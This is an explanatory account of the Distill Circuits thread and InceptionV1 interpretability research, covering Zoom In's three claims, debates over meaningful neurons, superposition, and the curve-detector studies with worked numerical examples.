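In March 2021 OpenAI added a version of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, to Microscope. The additions accompanied OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* and included a new technique that searches for the text most closely associated with a neuron. *200 COP in MI*, a later guide to open problems in the field, still recommended Microscope to people starting research on image models. OpenAI's announcement still linked to the site in August 2026, but that is only weak evidence that the site works.

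### The thread format

Distill's articles were usually long and polished and took a lot of work to make, which suited a new method better than a study of one family of neurons. In March 2020 the journal began an experiment with "threads", collections of short articles and critical comments on a narrow topic. The editors described the format as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of collected essays, and thought it might turn out great or terrible.

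Distill had already tried publishing a debate in August 2019, when it ran a discussion of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT. They argued that networks are easy to fool because they rely on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right label. In one experiment they altered pictures so that a network put them in the wrong category, relabelled them with that category and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did fairly well on ordinary pictures.

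Distill published six comments on the paper, two of them by Goh, with replies from its authors. Preetum Nakkiran, for example, made adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, which suggested that some adversarial examples are just bugs. Readers could find the new experiments, objections and replies in one place, whereas with a conference paper they would normally have had to search for them.

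The thread format let Distill publish research that was still in progress. The Circuits thread opened with *Zoom In*, which made three broad claims about neural networks. Distill invited articles on individual features or small circuits, along with commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. The editors told readers to treat the articles as early exploratory research. They planned to keep adding to the thread, and people could cite a single article or the whole collection.

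Authors proposed articles in an open Slack channel. People who had already written for the thread decided what to admit, and an uninvolved editor settled any disagreement. This was quicker than the usual months of outside review, and it let people who knew the subject decide. But everyone who wrote *Zoom In* worked at OpenAI when it came out, so the Clarity team initially controlled who else could join. Outside commentary was therefore more important than it would have been in an ordinary journal issue.

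Anyone could join the channel, and newcomers who didn't know where to start could ask for a small project, but most members were there to read. In mid-2020 Olah counted more than 300 members, about 20 of them active. About ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects, and there were several unpublished drafts. Cammarata and colleagues reported that the Distill Slack had more than 600 people by January 2021, but this seems to be the total for the whole Slack, so it can't be compared directly with Olah's figure.

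Some outsiders influenced the work. Olah and colleagues thanked Stefan Sietzen, Shahab Bakhtiari and Flora Liu for detailed feedback in the channel, and looked forward to articles by Sietzen in the thread. Sietzen is not in the thread's final list of authors, but Swee Kiat Lim, who had made the PyTorch version of Lucid, is listed as a co-author of *Visualizing Weights*.

The editors planned to try two threads before deciding whether to continue the format. The second also began in 2020 and was about self-organizing systems. Mordvintsev was one of its main contributors. Its articles from that year include *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* and *Self-Classifying MNIST Digits*, which both use a grid of cells that run the same small neural network and communicate only with their neighbours. In the first, the cells learn to grow from a single cell into a chosen picture and to repair it after damage.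 In the second, cells arranged in the shape of a handwritten digit exchange signals until they all classify the shape as the same digit.

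## Zoom In, March 2020: three claims about neural networks

*Zoom In*, published in Distill on 10 March 2020, proposes that researchers study neural networks the way biologists study cells. Most interpretability work at the time sought a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues asked what people would find if they spent thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and the weights between them. They compared this approach to the microscope, which gave biologists a closer view of animals and plants and also a new object to study, the cell.

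### The three claims

The essay makes three claims, which its authors called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

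Formally, a feature is any single number that the network computes from its input. In the essay, it is always a direction, and often just one neuron. The first claim is mainly that features are typically meaningful, meaning they respond to some property a person could put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A meaningful feature may still be noisy.

A circuit is a part of the network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between features in neighbouring layers. If the nodes are directions n₁ and n₂ instead of single neurons, the weight between them is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the table of weights between the layers. For example, if a direction has components of 0.6 along a wheel neuron and 0.8 along a window neuron, and those neurons connect to a later car neuron with weights 0.5 and 0.25, the weight from the direction to the car neuron is 0.6×0.5 + 0.8×0.25 = 0.5. In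 a convolutional layer, each edge is a small grid of such weights, one for each relative position. Where InceptionV1 compresses its channels before a larger filter, the team multiplied the two steps together and treated the product as one set of weights. This ignores the ReLU between them, so the weights in the diagrams are approximate.

Olah and colleagues meant the claims both as statements about networks and as advice on how to study them. They compared the claims to three about cells that textbooks attribute to the biologist Theodor Schwann in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. Biologists still accept both ideas. His third claim, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state beliefs in a strong form, even at the risk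 of being wrong in the same way.

Universality had the weakest support of the three claims, and "Zoom In" called the evidence for it anecdotal. If the claim holds in its strongest form, the paper argued, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, the paper held that research could continue, but researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that developers stop replacing them every year.

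### The dispute over meaningful neurons

In 2020 many researchers assumed that some neurons are meaningful, while many others thought the reported cases were mistakes. Olah and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what the two sides disagreed about. The sceptical papers were often more careful than the press accounts of them, and people lacked words for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that happens to correlate with an object.

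Some of the doubt came from removing neurons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit was for one category:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for its best category and 1 for the rest scores 0.5. A score of 1 means the unit responds to only one category. The researchers then ablated each unit, fixing its activation at zero, and measured how much worse the network did.

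Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks rely mainly on selective units by removing units and measuring the damage. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Removing selective units from an ImageNet network did no more harm than removing others. They warned that studying highly selective units, or finding the inputs that activate them most, might be misleading.

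Three months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 categories lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it is easy to miss. Removing the five most informative units for a category lowered its accuracy by about 28 points, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity predicts damage to overall accuracy poorly, but found that it predicts damage to particular categories well.

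Ablation is also limited because it shows what happens to a network that was trained with the unit in place, which may differ from what a network needs to learn. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe how they avoided this problem in an earlier experiment by penalizing class selectivity during training. The networks did about as well without the selectivity, and some did better.

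These results matter less for *Zoom In* than they appear to, because they concern selectivity for classes. Curves occur in pictures of almost everything, so a perfect curve detector would have low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues said they had not measured selectivity for features and did not know whether their findings would extend to it.

Another doubt was that networks might recognise only textures. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to make 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed the pictures to people and to four networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 31.2% for InceptionV1.

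The training data seem largely responsible for the bias toward texture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape choices rose from 22% to 81%. Their test also measures only the network's final answer, and a network can contain neurons that detect the shape of a head and still give more weight to fur when the two conflict. But anyone who labels a neuron "dog head" after seeing what excites it has to rule out that it detects fur. In his conference talk later in 2020, Olah raised this problem for neuron 4b:409, which might have been a snout detector with a wide field of view, or a detector of some texture found only on heads. He thought it was more likely a head detector because its feature visualization combined a snout, eyes and fur in one arrangement.

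The most awkward result for the first claim came from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which Distill had debated the previous summer. They called a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after an adversary slightly changes the picture. In the stricter form of their relabelling experiment, they changed every picture imperceptibly and gave all the pictures in a category the same wrong label, so that dogs, for example, always became "cats". A network that learned from visible cues would then call real dogs cats and do worse than chance on ordinary pictures. The network trained on these pictures reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. A network trained on randomly assigned wrong labels reached 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training.

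Even when visible cues are available, networks also learn from patterns that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They also thought that the constraints researchers use to make visualizations readable hide these patterns. *Zoom In* cites their paper as part of the sceptical literature but does not answer it directly. Its main reply to the sceptics is a set of worked examples. For curve detectors, it lists seven kinds of evidence, which later articles in the thread developed. For higher layers, its main example is a circuit that detects dogs' heads.

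### The dog-head circuit

The circuit spans four layers of InceptionV1. Over three of them the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right:

1. Neurons in each pathway respond to a head, or a head with a neck, in one orientation. The weights of a "head with neck" neuron are positive for a head only on the correct side.
2. Neurons in the left pathway excite the next layer's left-facing neurons and inhibit its right-facing ones. The right pathway does the reverse.
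3. In the last step, some neurons have positive weights from both pathways and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

To illustrate the inhibition, suppose the evidence for a left-facing head is 3 and for a right-facing head is 1, and each neuron in the next layer takes its own side's evidence minus the other's. This gives 2 and −2. ReLU turns these into 2 and 0, which removes the weaker reading, and a neuron that adds the two pathways outputs 2. If both sides started at 3, they would cancel, and the final neuron would output 0. For this reason, Olah and colleagues compared part of the circuit's behaviour to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

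The final step also depends on position. The area where a head excites the final neuron extends from the centre in a different direction for each orientation, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing dogs can fall on the same point.

The team called this arrangement "unioning over cases". A neuron could also recognise heads from either side in a cruder way, by responding to eyes, fur and a snout however they were arranged. The team was somewhat surprised that gradient descent had produced the more elaborate solution. They also noted that more direct connections run from parts of the head to the later head detectors, so the two pathways are not the whole mechanism.

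In his talk, Olah described an editing test of this account to answer the question of how the team knew it wasn't fooling itself. When the team removed the right-facing detector for a head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is better evidence than a resemblance between pictures, because the account predicts which animals the network should misclassify. If the later neurons ignored arrangement, the errors should not depend on the direction an animal faced. However, Olah's slides give no figures and do not report how the same edit affected left-facing animals, so they don't show whether the effect was specific to right-facing ones. *Zoom In* had promised a fuller analysis of the circuit, which would include editing its weights to test the theory.

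### Cars stored among dogs

The essay's third circuit begins with a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars. Its weights are positive for windows at the top of its field of view and for wheels at the bottom. It connects to a number of neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, rather than to the car detector one would expect there.

This makes those neurons polysemantic, like 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron from *Feature Visualization*. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because its visualizations showed whiskers and furry legs in some places and shiny car fronts in others.

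Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for reading circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships that nobody can examine individually. The team hoped that researchers might "unfold" a network into a larger one with purer features, or train networks that never became polysemantic.

The car circuit also suggested why such neurons exist. The network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c and mixed them afterwards, so the mixing was not a failure to separate them. The team called this superposition and thought it saved neurons for more important tasks. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

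### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows how this can work. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles. Three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. The next layer recovers a feature by taking the dot product of that activation with the feature's direction and applying ReLU. The dot product of any two of these directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5.

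| Features present | Activation | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A appears alone, the other two features read −0.5, and ReLU removes this error. When A and B appear together, each reads at only half strength, and when all three appear together, they cancel out to zero.

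Whether the arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features coincide. If A, B and C are each present 5% of the time, independently of one another, two or more coincide in about 0.7% of cases. A layer that stored only A and B at right angles would miss C whenever it appeared, or 5% of the time. If each feature is present half the time, both arrangements go wrong in half of all cases, so sharing no longer reduces the error rate.

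The trick is less limited in higher dimensions than in two. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Any two features that use these directions interfere with each other only a little.

### Superposition since 2020

*Zoom In* inferred superposition from one circuit in a trained network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper on which Olah was also an author, showed that it can arise in training. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features *x* into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

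h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, and the biases *b* can remove small amounts of interference. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent. When features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, a network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

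The best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features is the triangle above. Elhage and colleagues defined the share of a dimension that each feature gets. For the triangle it is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, where the 1 is the feature's overlap with itself and each 0.25 is its squared overlap with another feature. They also found that when features have to share space, networks tend to combine those that rarely occur together, which fits the example of cars and dogs. But they used synthetic data with features they had chosen in advance, and they said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

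That difficulty remained in 2025. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that interference explains why networks are so easy to fool. If 100 features each overlap a target by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for the target by 1. In toy models, more superposition generally made networks easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real vision network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because nobody knows how to control superposition in such networks. They could not measure superposition directly either, but sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition.

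Gorton and Lewis also reinterpreted the 2019 relabelling experiment. They argue that the imperceptible changes activate interfering combinations of useful circuits, and that a new network can learn from those. If they are right, the invisible patterns consist partly of ordinary features, and the experiment is weaker evidence against *Zoom In*'s first claim. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links interference to attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the 2019 explanation for some attacks but classes others as "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, changes the degree of superposition in toy models.

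### Interpretability as a natural science

Superposition was one of several patterns that the team kept finding in InceptionV1 and other models. They called these patterns motifs, a term from systems biology for small arrangements that recur in large networks. Other motifs were unioning over cases and equivariance, in which rotated copies of a feature have correspondingly rotated weights. Understanding a motif helps a researcher understand other circuits that contain it, and Olah and colleagues thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits. In his talk, Olah mentioned an obstacle to searching for motifs as biologists do. Biologists' graphs have few connections, whereas in an artificial network nearly every neuron in one layer connects to nearly every neuron in the next.

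Zoom In ends by discussing how to judge interpretability research. It draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described fields that have not yet agreed on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. Interpretability seemed to be such a field. Researchers from machine learning tended to want a benchmark that would score each method, and those from human-computer interaction wanted to test methods on users. Both approaches measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues suggested treating the work as natural science instead, and judging it by whether its claims about a network are true.

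A whole network is so complicated that statements about it are hard to test, but statements about a circuit with a dozen features are much easier to test. Anyone who understands such a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, and for very small circuits they can do so mathematically. However, each statement about a circuit covers very little. The team hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about its circuits.

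*Zoom In* also defended work that was not yet quantitative, comparing it to Robert Hooke's qualitative discovery of the cell. The microscope had languished as a scientific tool for about fifty years until Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The example shows that qualitative work can be valuable, but plenty of it leads nowhere, and the comparison gives no way to tell in advance which work will succeed.

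### Cherry-picking, falsification and scale

Leavitt and Morcos published the fullest criticism in October 2020. They criticised much of the field and listed *Zoom In* among the papers that based claims only on visualization or other qualitative evidence. They thought that a vivid picture makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate. Researchers who inspect pictures by eye may choose the ones that fit their hypothesis, perhaps without realising it, or see what they expect to see, as in a Rorschach test.

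"Zoom In" also repeated an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár of how a picture optimized to activate a neuron can mislead. If a neuron responds to random noise, such as the grey static of an untuned television, optimization may produce a plain grey square, because that is the single most probable picture under that kind of noise. The square looks nothing like the static.

The charge of cherry-picking is partly fair to *Zoom In*, which presents three circuits from a network that the team had picked for its readable neurons. The team replied that it had studied thousands of neurons and would publish overviews of every feature it understood. A 2020 user study by Borowski and colleagues gives the team some support, since people were no better at predicting the activity of channels the Distill authors had singled out than of channels chosen at random. But that study tested descriptions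 of neurons, and nobody had drawn a random sample of circuits.

To show what makes a hypothesis falsifiable, Leavitt and Morcos wrote progressively stronger versions of one. The weakest was "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", where DNN stands for deep neural network. They rejected it because "foundation" is too vague for any result to count against it. The wording is very close to *Zoom In*'s first claim, which calls features the "fundamental unit". In the strongest version, removing neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, and removing the more selective ones should lower it more. If the network instead represents curves across many neurons, removing a direction that combines them should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

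The two sides agreed surprisingly closely on the standard, since *Zoom In* also called for predictions about edited weights, such as the one in the dog-head test. The broad claims are harder to falsify. The first claim covers directions as well as neurons, so it would survive either outcome of the test that Leavitt and Morcos proposed, and superposition can explain any neuron that turns out to be polysemantic. The claim would be seriously weakened if a large part of a network's behaviour depended on features that nobody could describe. The team did not yet understand most of InceptionV1's neurons well, which left that possibility open. Olah also said in his talk that some models trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features.

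The remaining objection is about scale. The layers mixed4c and mixed4d alone have 512 × 528 = 270,336 pairs of neurons between them, and larger models have far more. Leavitt and Morcos argued that inspection by eye cannot cover enough models, examples and settings to establish a general result. An explanation of 95% of a network could also leave out the part that matters most. One way to check would be to delete everything unexplained and see how much worse the network does. Olah treated scaling as an open problem and hoped that researchers would find larger structures into which circuits fit. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) addresses how a program could find circuits such as the car detector, which people had found by hand.

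Work that intervenes on a network's parts has since come closer to what Leavitt and Morcos wanted. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), this work has produced more weakly or moderately falsifiable hypotheses. The paper argues that a properly testable claim also needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure, and that current methods still fall short.

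## Early vision and curve detectors, April 2020 to January 2021

In April 2020 the Clarity team published a catalogue of the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers as part of the Circuits thread. It sorts the neurons into families, such as a dozen neurons that detect the same pattern at different angles or in different colours. The catalogue grew out of Olah's plan to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network.

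The team began with early vision because it was the easiest part of the network to study. Its layers are close to the pixels and contain relatively few neurons, and its circuits are only a few steps deep. For the same reasons, success there is weaker evidence about the other nine tenths of the network.

### The first five layers

| Layer | Neurons | Typical families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
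| conv2d1 | 64 | complex Gabors, colour contrast, low-frequency patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour, high-low frequency |
| mixed3b | 480 | object boundaries, larger curves, spirals, parted fur, crude heads |

A Gabor filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes that responds to an edge at one angle. Nearly every vision network learns such filters in its first layer, but InceptionV1's are unusually messy. The team suspected this was because the error signal barely reached the first layer during training, since the network predates some of the techniques that now make deep networks easier to train.

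Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite signs. The vertical edge filter described at the start gives 1.9 for an edge from dark to bright and 0 for the reverse, and its partner does the opposite. A neuron in conv2d1 that adds the two outputs gives 1.9 for both edges. The catalogue calls such a neuron a complex Gabor, after the complex cells that neuroscientists found in the visual cortex. These neurons also combine several filters, which makes them less sensitive to the edge's exact position.

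In conv2d2, the weights combine adjacent edge segments into detectors for lines, corners and tiny curves. These detectors are still crude, and most respond moderately to an incomplete version of their pattern.

One family of neurons in mixed3a detects the absence of colour. Nearly all of its large weights are negative. Suppose such a neuron has a bias of 1 and a weight of −2 from each of several colour detectors. On a grey patch, the colour detectors output 0 and the neuron outputs 1. If any colour detector outputs 1, the total is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron computes something like "not (red or blue or green)". This is probably useful to later layers, since some ImageNet photographs are black and white.

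The boundary detectors in mixed3b combine several cues that one object ends and another begins, including a change of colour and a change from fine texture to blur. They mostly respond to these changes in either direction. The blur cue comes from the high-low frequency detectors one layer earlier. The team thought the network learned those detectors because they help it detect boundaries, since training only produces features that later layers can use.

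Many neurons in mixed3b don't fit into any family. Some seem to be partly formed detectors for a part of an animal, but they still respond to many other things, so they are hard to describe either in terms of simple lines and colours or by the name of an object.

### How the team assigned the families

To assign a neuron to a family, the team looked at its feature visualization, its dataset examples, the weights that build it and the later neurons that use it. The team studied a few neurons for months and others for only a few minutes. It described the families as ad hoc groupings created for human convenience. It suspected that some were real groupings in the network, but had little confidence in others. It compared the exercise to the story of Mendeleev laying out the chemical elements on cards before anyone could explain why they formed a table.

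An existing automatic method, Network Dissection, compares a neuron's activity with regions of pictures that people have labelled, and gives the neuron the best-matching label. In mixed3b, it often weakly matched apparent curve or boundary detectors to objects that such an early layer was unlikely to recognise. Its best match for neuron 372 was "cat", but the team thought the neuron detected whiskers pointing left. The method can't describe a feature that isn't on its fixed list of labels. People can invent new labels, but someone then has to check them, and nobody outside the team had done so for most of the catalogue. Readers could at least inspect the evidence by clicking on a neuron to see the 50 neurons most strongly connected to it in the layer before and the 50 in the layer after.

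In mid-2020 Olah counted about 3,000 neurons that the team understood "quite well". The team had applied several techniques to thousands of neurons, but very unevenly, so the figure is best read as the number of neurons for which it had a description it believed. The team had tested only a small fraction of those descriptions in careful experiments. In 2025 Bozoukov still listed an overall understanding of InceptionV1 as future work, and proposed automatic descriptions and dashboards that display all the features at once.

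### Why curves

The team experimented most carefully on a family of ten neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves. These neurons respond most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The team published a study of the neurons' behaviour in June 2020 and a study of their weights in January 2021.

Curves were useful for arguing with sceptics. Almost everyone accepted that networks learn edge detectors, but many doubted that they learn detectors for ears or cars, and curves fall between the two. Curves are also easy to draw, so a researcher can vary one property at a time, and the circuit is short enough to trace back to the pixels. But recognising curves in photographs is hard, and programmers had worked on it for decades. InceptionV1 learned to do it even though it was trained only to name the right category for each image.

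In the thread's opening essay, Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence that the neurons detect curves. They meant the list as a general kit for testing any feature:

1. Feature visualization: optimizing a picture to activate the neuron produces a curve.
2. Dataset examples: the photographs that activate it strongly contain curves in the expected orientation.
3. Synthetic examples: it responds as expected to drawn curves of different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds.
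4. Joint tuning: when a photograph that activates one detector rotates, that detector falls silent and the next one starts to respond.
5. Implementation: the weights leading into the neuron amount to a readable method of detecting curves.
6. Use: the later neurons that draw on it detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Handwritten circuits: a person who sets the weights by hand, using this explanation, gets similar detectors.

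The first four concern what the neurons do, and the last three concern the weights. They aren't fully independent; for example, the first two can both miss what a neuron does when it is only weakly active.

The team separated several claims that people often combine when they say a neuron "detects curves". The neuron has to respond to the curve itself, not to something that accompanies curves. It has to respond to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour or texture. It should have no second, unrelated function. And the family of neurons as a whole should cover every orientation. A sceptic could accept that a neuron responds to curves but doubt that this is its only function, so each claim needed its own experiments.

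### One neuron across its whole range

Some of the work was slow and manual, so the team did it for only one neuron, 3b:379. Its activation before ReLU averages about −200 and rises above zero, meaning the neuron fires, in 11% of cases. Above zero, higher values become exponentially rarer.

Next, the team sampled images from the whole range of activations instead of only from the top. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the feature visualization. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or broken by an angle. Values around zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves rotated more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. User studies based on the most extreme images lacked the kind of evidence this gradual decline provides.

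Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most strongly were of clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, the team used attribution between adjacent layers, multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight, and then made a feature visualization of all these contributions together. For the clock images, the visualization showed the curve of the rim.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. He drew a fixed number of images from each band of 100 units of activation and labeled each one a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing another way, or unrelated. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and curves activated the neuron most strongly.

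But strong activations are so rare that they do not show up on an ordinary graph of how often each value occurs. By this estimate, the neuron fired weakly or not at all for most of the images Cammarata would have called curves. The team partly attributed this to labelling errors. The neuron did not fire in 89 of every 100 cases, so wrongly labelling just 1% of those as curves would add almost one apparent miss per 100 cases. For this reason the team did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual way to report how many of a detector's detections are correct and how many targets it misses.

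"Curve Detectors" measured how much each kind of image contributed to a neuron's average output, multiplying each activation by how often it occurs. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 in 1% of cases, 1 in 10% of cases and 0 in the rest. The strong responses are one in eleven of its activations but supply half of its average output, because 10 × 0.01 and 1 × 0.10 both equal 0.1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the output of neuron 3b:379.

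That leaves 45%, a large share for a neuron that is supposed to detect only curves. The team's explanation was that Cammarata had missed faint curves and that noisy images sometimes set the neuron off. The first part has some support. After labelling hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint arc was there, and the attribution pictures did show arcs in many images he had labelled unrelated. On that basis the team suggested that the neuron was better than a person at finding subtle curves. But an attribution picture only shows which earlier line and curve neurons contributed, so it would also show an arc if noise had set those neurons off by mistake. Cammarata did all the labelling, and a second person's labels would have helped to separate his errors from the neuron's.

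### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

To control the stimulus, the team rendered thousands of simple curves of varying orientation and curvature and plotted each neuron's response as a heatmap. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Filling in the shape or changing its colours made little difference.

Tighter curves activated each neuron over a wider range of orientations, as geometry would suggest, since a straight line has only one orientation and a full circle contains an arc in every orientation. The neurons also responded somewhat to straight edges at the matching orientation, because a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius.

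This tolerance raised the possibility that the neurons respond to almost any shape at the right angle, so the team tested them on sharp corners. A corner activated a neuron when either arm lined up with part of the preferred curve, and activated it most when both nearly did. As the team gradually rounded the corner, the peak response rose at each step. A curve detector should behave this way, though the team could not test every possible shape.

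To test joint tuning, the team took photographs that strongly activated one of the ten neurons, rotated them and recorded the responses of all ten. Each neuron responded most strongly at its preferred orientation, and its response fell smoothly as the image rotated away, while the next neuron's rose. This showed that the ten neurons respond to the same thing at different angles, which studying a single neuron could not show.

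The curve detectors respond to curves across a wide range of pictures, but the team also called them fragile. The heatmaps had wispy edges because barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations. The team varied only these two properties, so an attacker who could change every pixel could presumably have a much larger effect. The team had seen the same weakness in edge detectors as early as conv2d1.

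### Gaps, echoes and combing

The ten neurons did not cover every orientation. When the team plotted the neurons' responses around a circle, two large gaps appeared at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. A separate group of "double curve" detectors partly explained the gaps. They respond to curves in two quite different orientations and partly fill the gaps. Including them preserved the claim that the layer covers every orientation, but a neuron with two preferred orientations is harder to interpret.

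Curve neurons also occur in the neighbouring layers. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a have "echoes", weaker responses to curves facing the opposite way, which disappear by mixed3b. In mixed4a the neurons seem to respond to objects. Neuron 4a:406 looked like an upward curve detector with confusing responses at two other angles until the team examined the photographs that activated it, which showed the rims of cups and pans viewed at a slant. It is better described as a detector of tilted circles. The team admitted that distinguishing curve detectors from cup detectors was a matter of judgement.

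Curve detectors respond a little more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. This effect, called "combing", also appears in line detectors, in networks trained on places instead of objects, and possibly in one cell from a monkey's visual cortex. The team considered several explanations but had no clear favourite. Combing might reflect the fact that many curved objects have such lines, as wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim. It might help the network use curves to detect fur, or increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings. It might also be a by-product of how the network rejects repeated textures, with no use of its own.

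The team found a use for the curve neurons. A program could trace the curves in a photograph by optimizing the parameters of a smooth line to match the neurons' responses. When it also used neuron groups from non-negative matrix factorization, it could find butterflies and trace their outlines. The team expected purpose-built algorithms to trace curves better, and its own program added unwanted comb teeth.

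The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family, but its ten neurons, out of 10,000, took months. In response to the worry that studying the rest this way would take too long, they said that they had understood the basics at first glance and that the months had only added detail. That seems true for curves. It is less reassuring for the rest of the catalogue, because a first glance could be wrong about a less obvious family, and only the slow work would reveal the mistake.

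### How lines become curves

The January 2021 article, *Curve Circuits*, explains how the network builds these detectors. The central idea is the tangent, the straight line that touches a curve at one point and shows its direction there. Each short piece of a large curve looks like its tangent, or like a smaller curve in the same orientation. A neuron in a later layer can therefore detect the large curve by checking for the right small piece at each point along it.

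A toy arch detector shows the arithmetic. Its inputs come from earlier neurons that detect whether a line is rising, flat or falling at each of three positions. The weights are +1 for rising on the left, flat in the middle and falling on the right, −1 for falling on the left and rising on the right, and 0 for all other inputs. The bias is −1.

| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Total | After ReLU |
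|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | rising | flat | falling | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Arch with one side flattened | rising | flat | flat | 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Straight line | flat | flat | flat | 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch | falling | flat | rising | −1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but they follow the same order as the real images for 3b:379, with good curves at the top, imperfect curves lower, straight lines near zero and opposing curves below zero.

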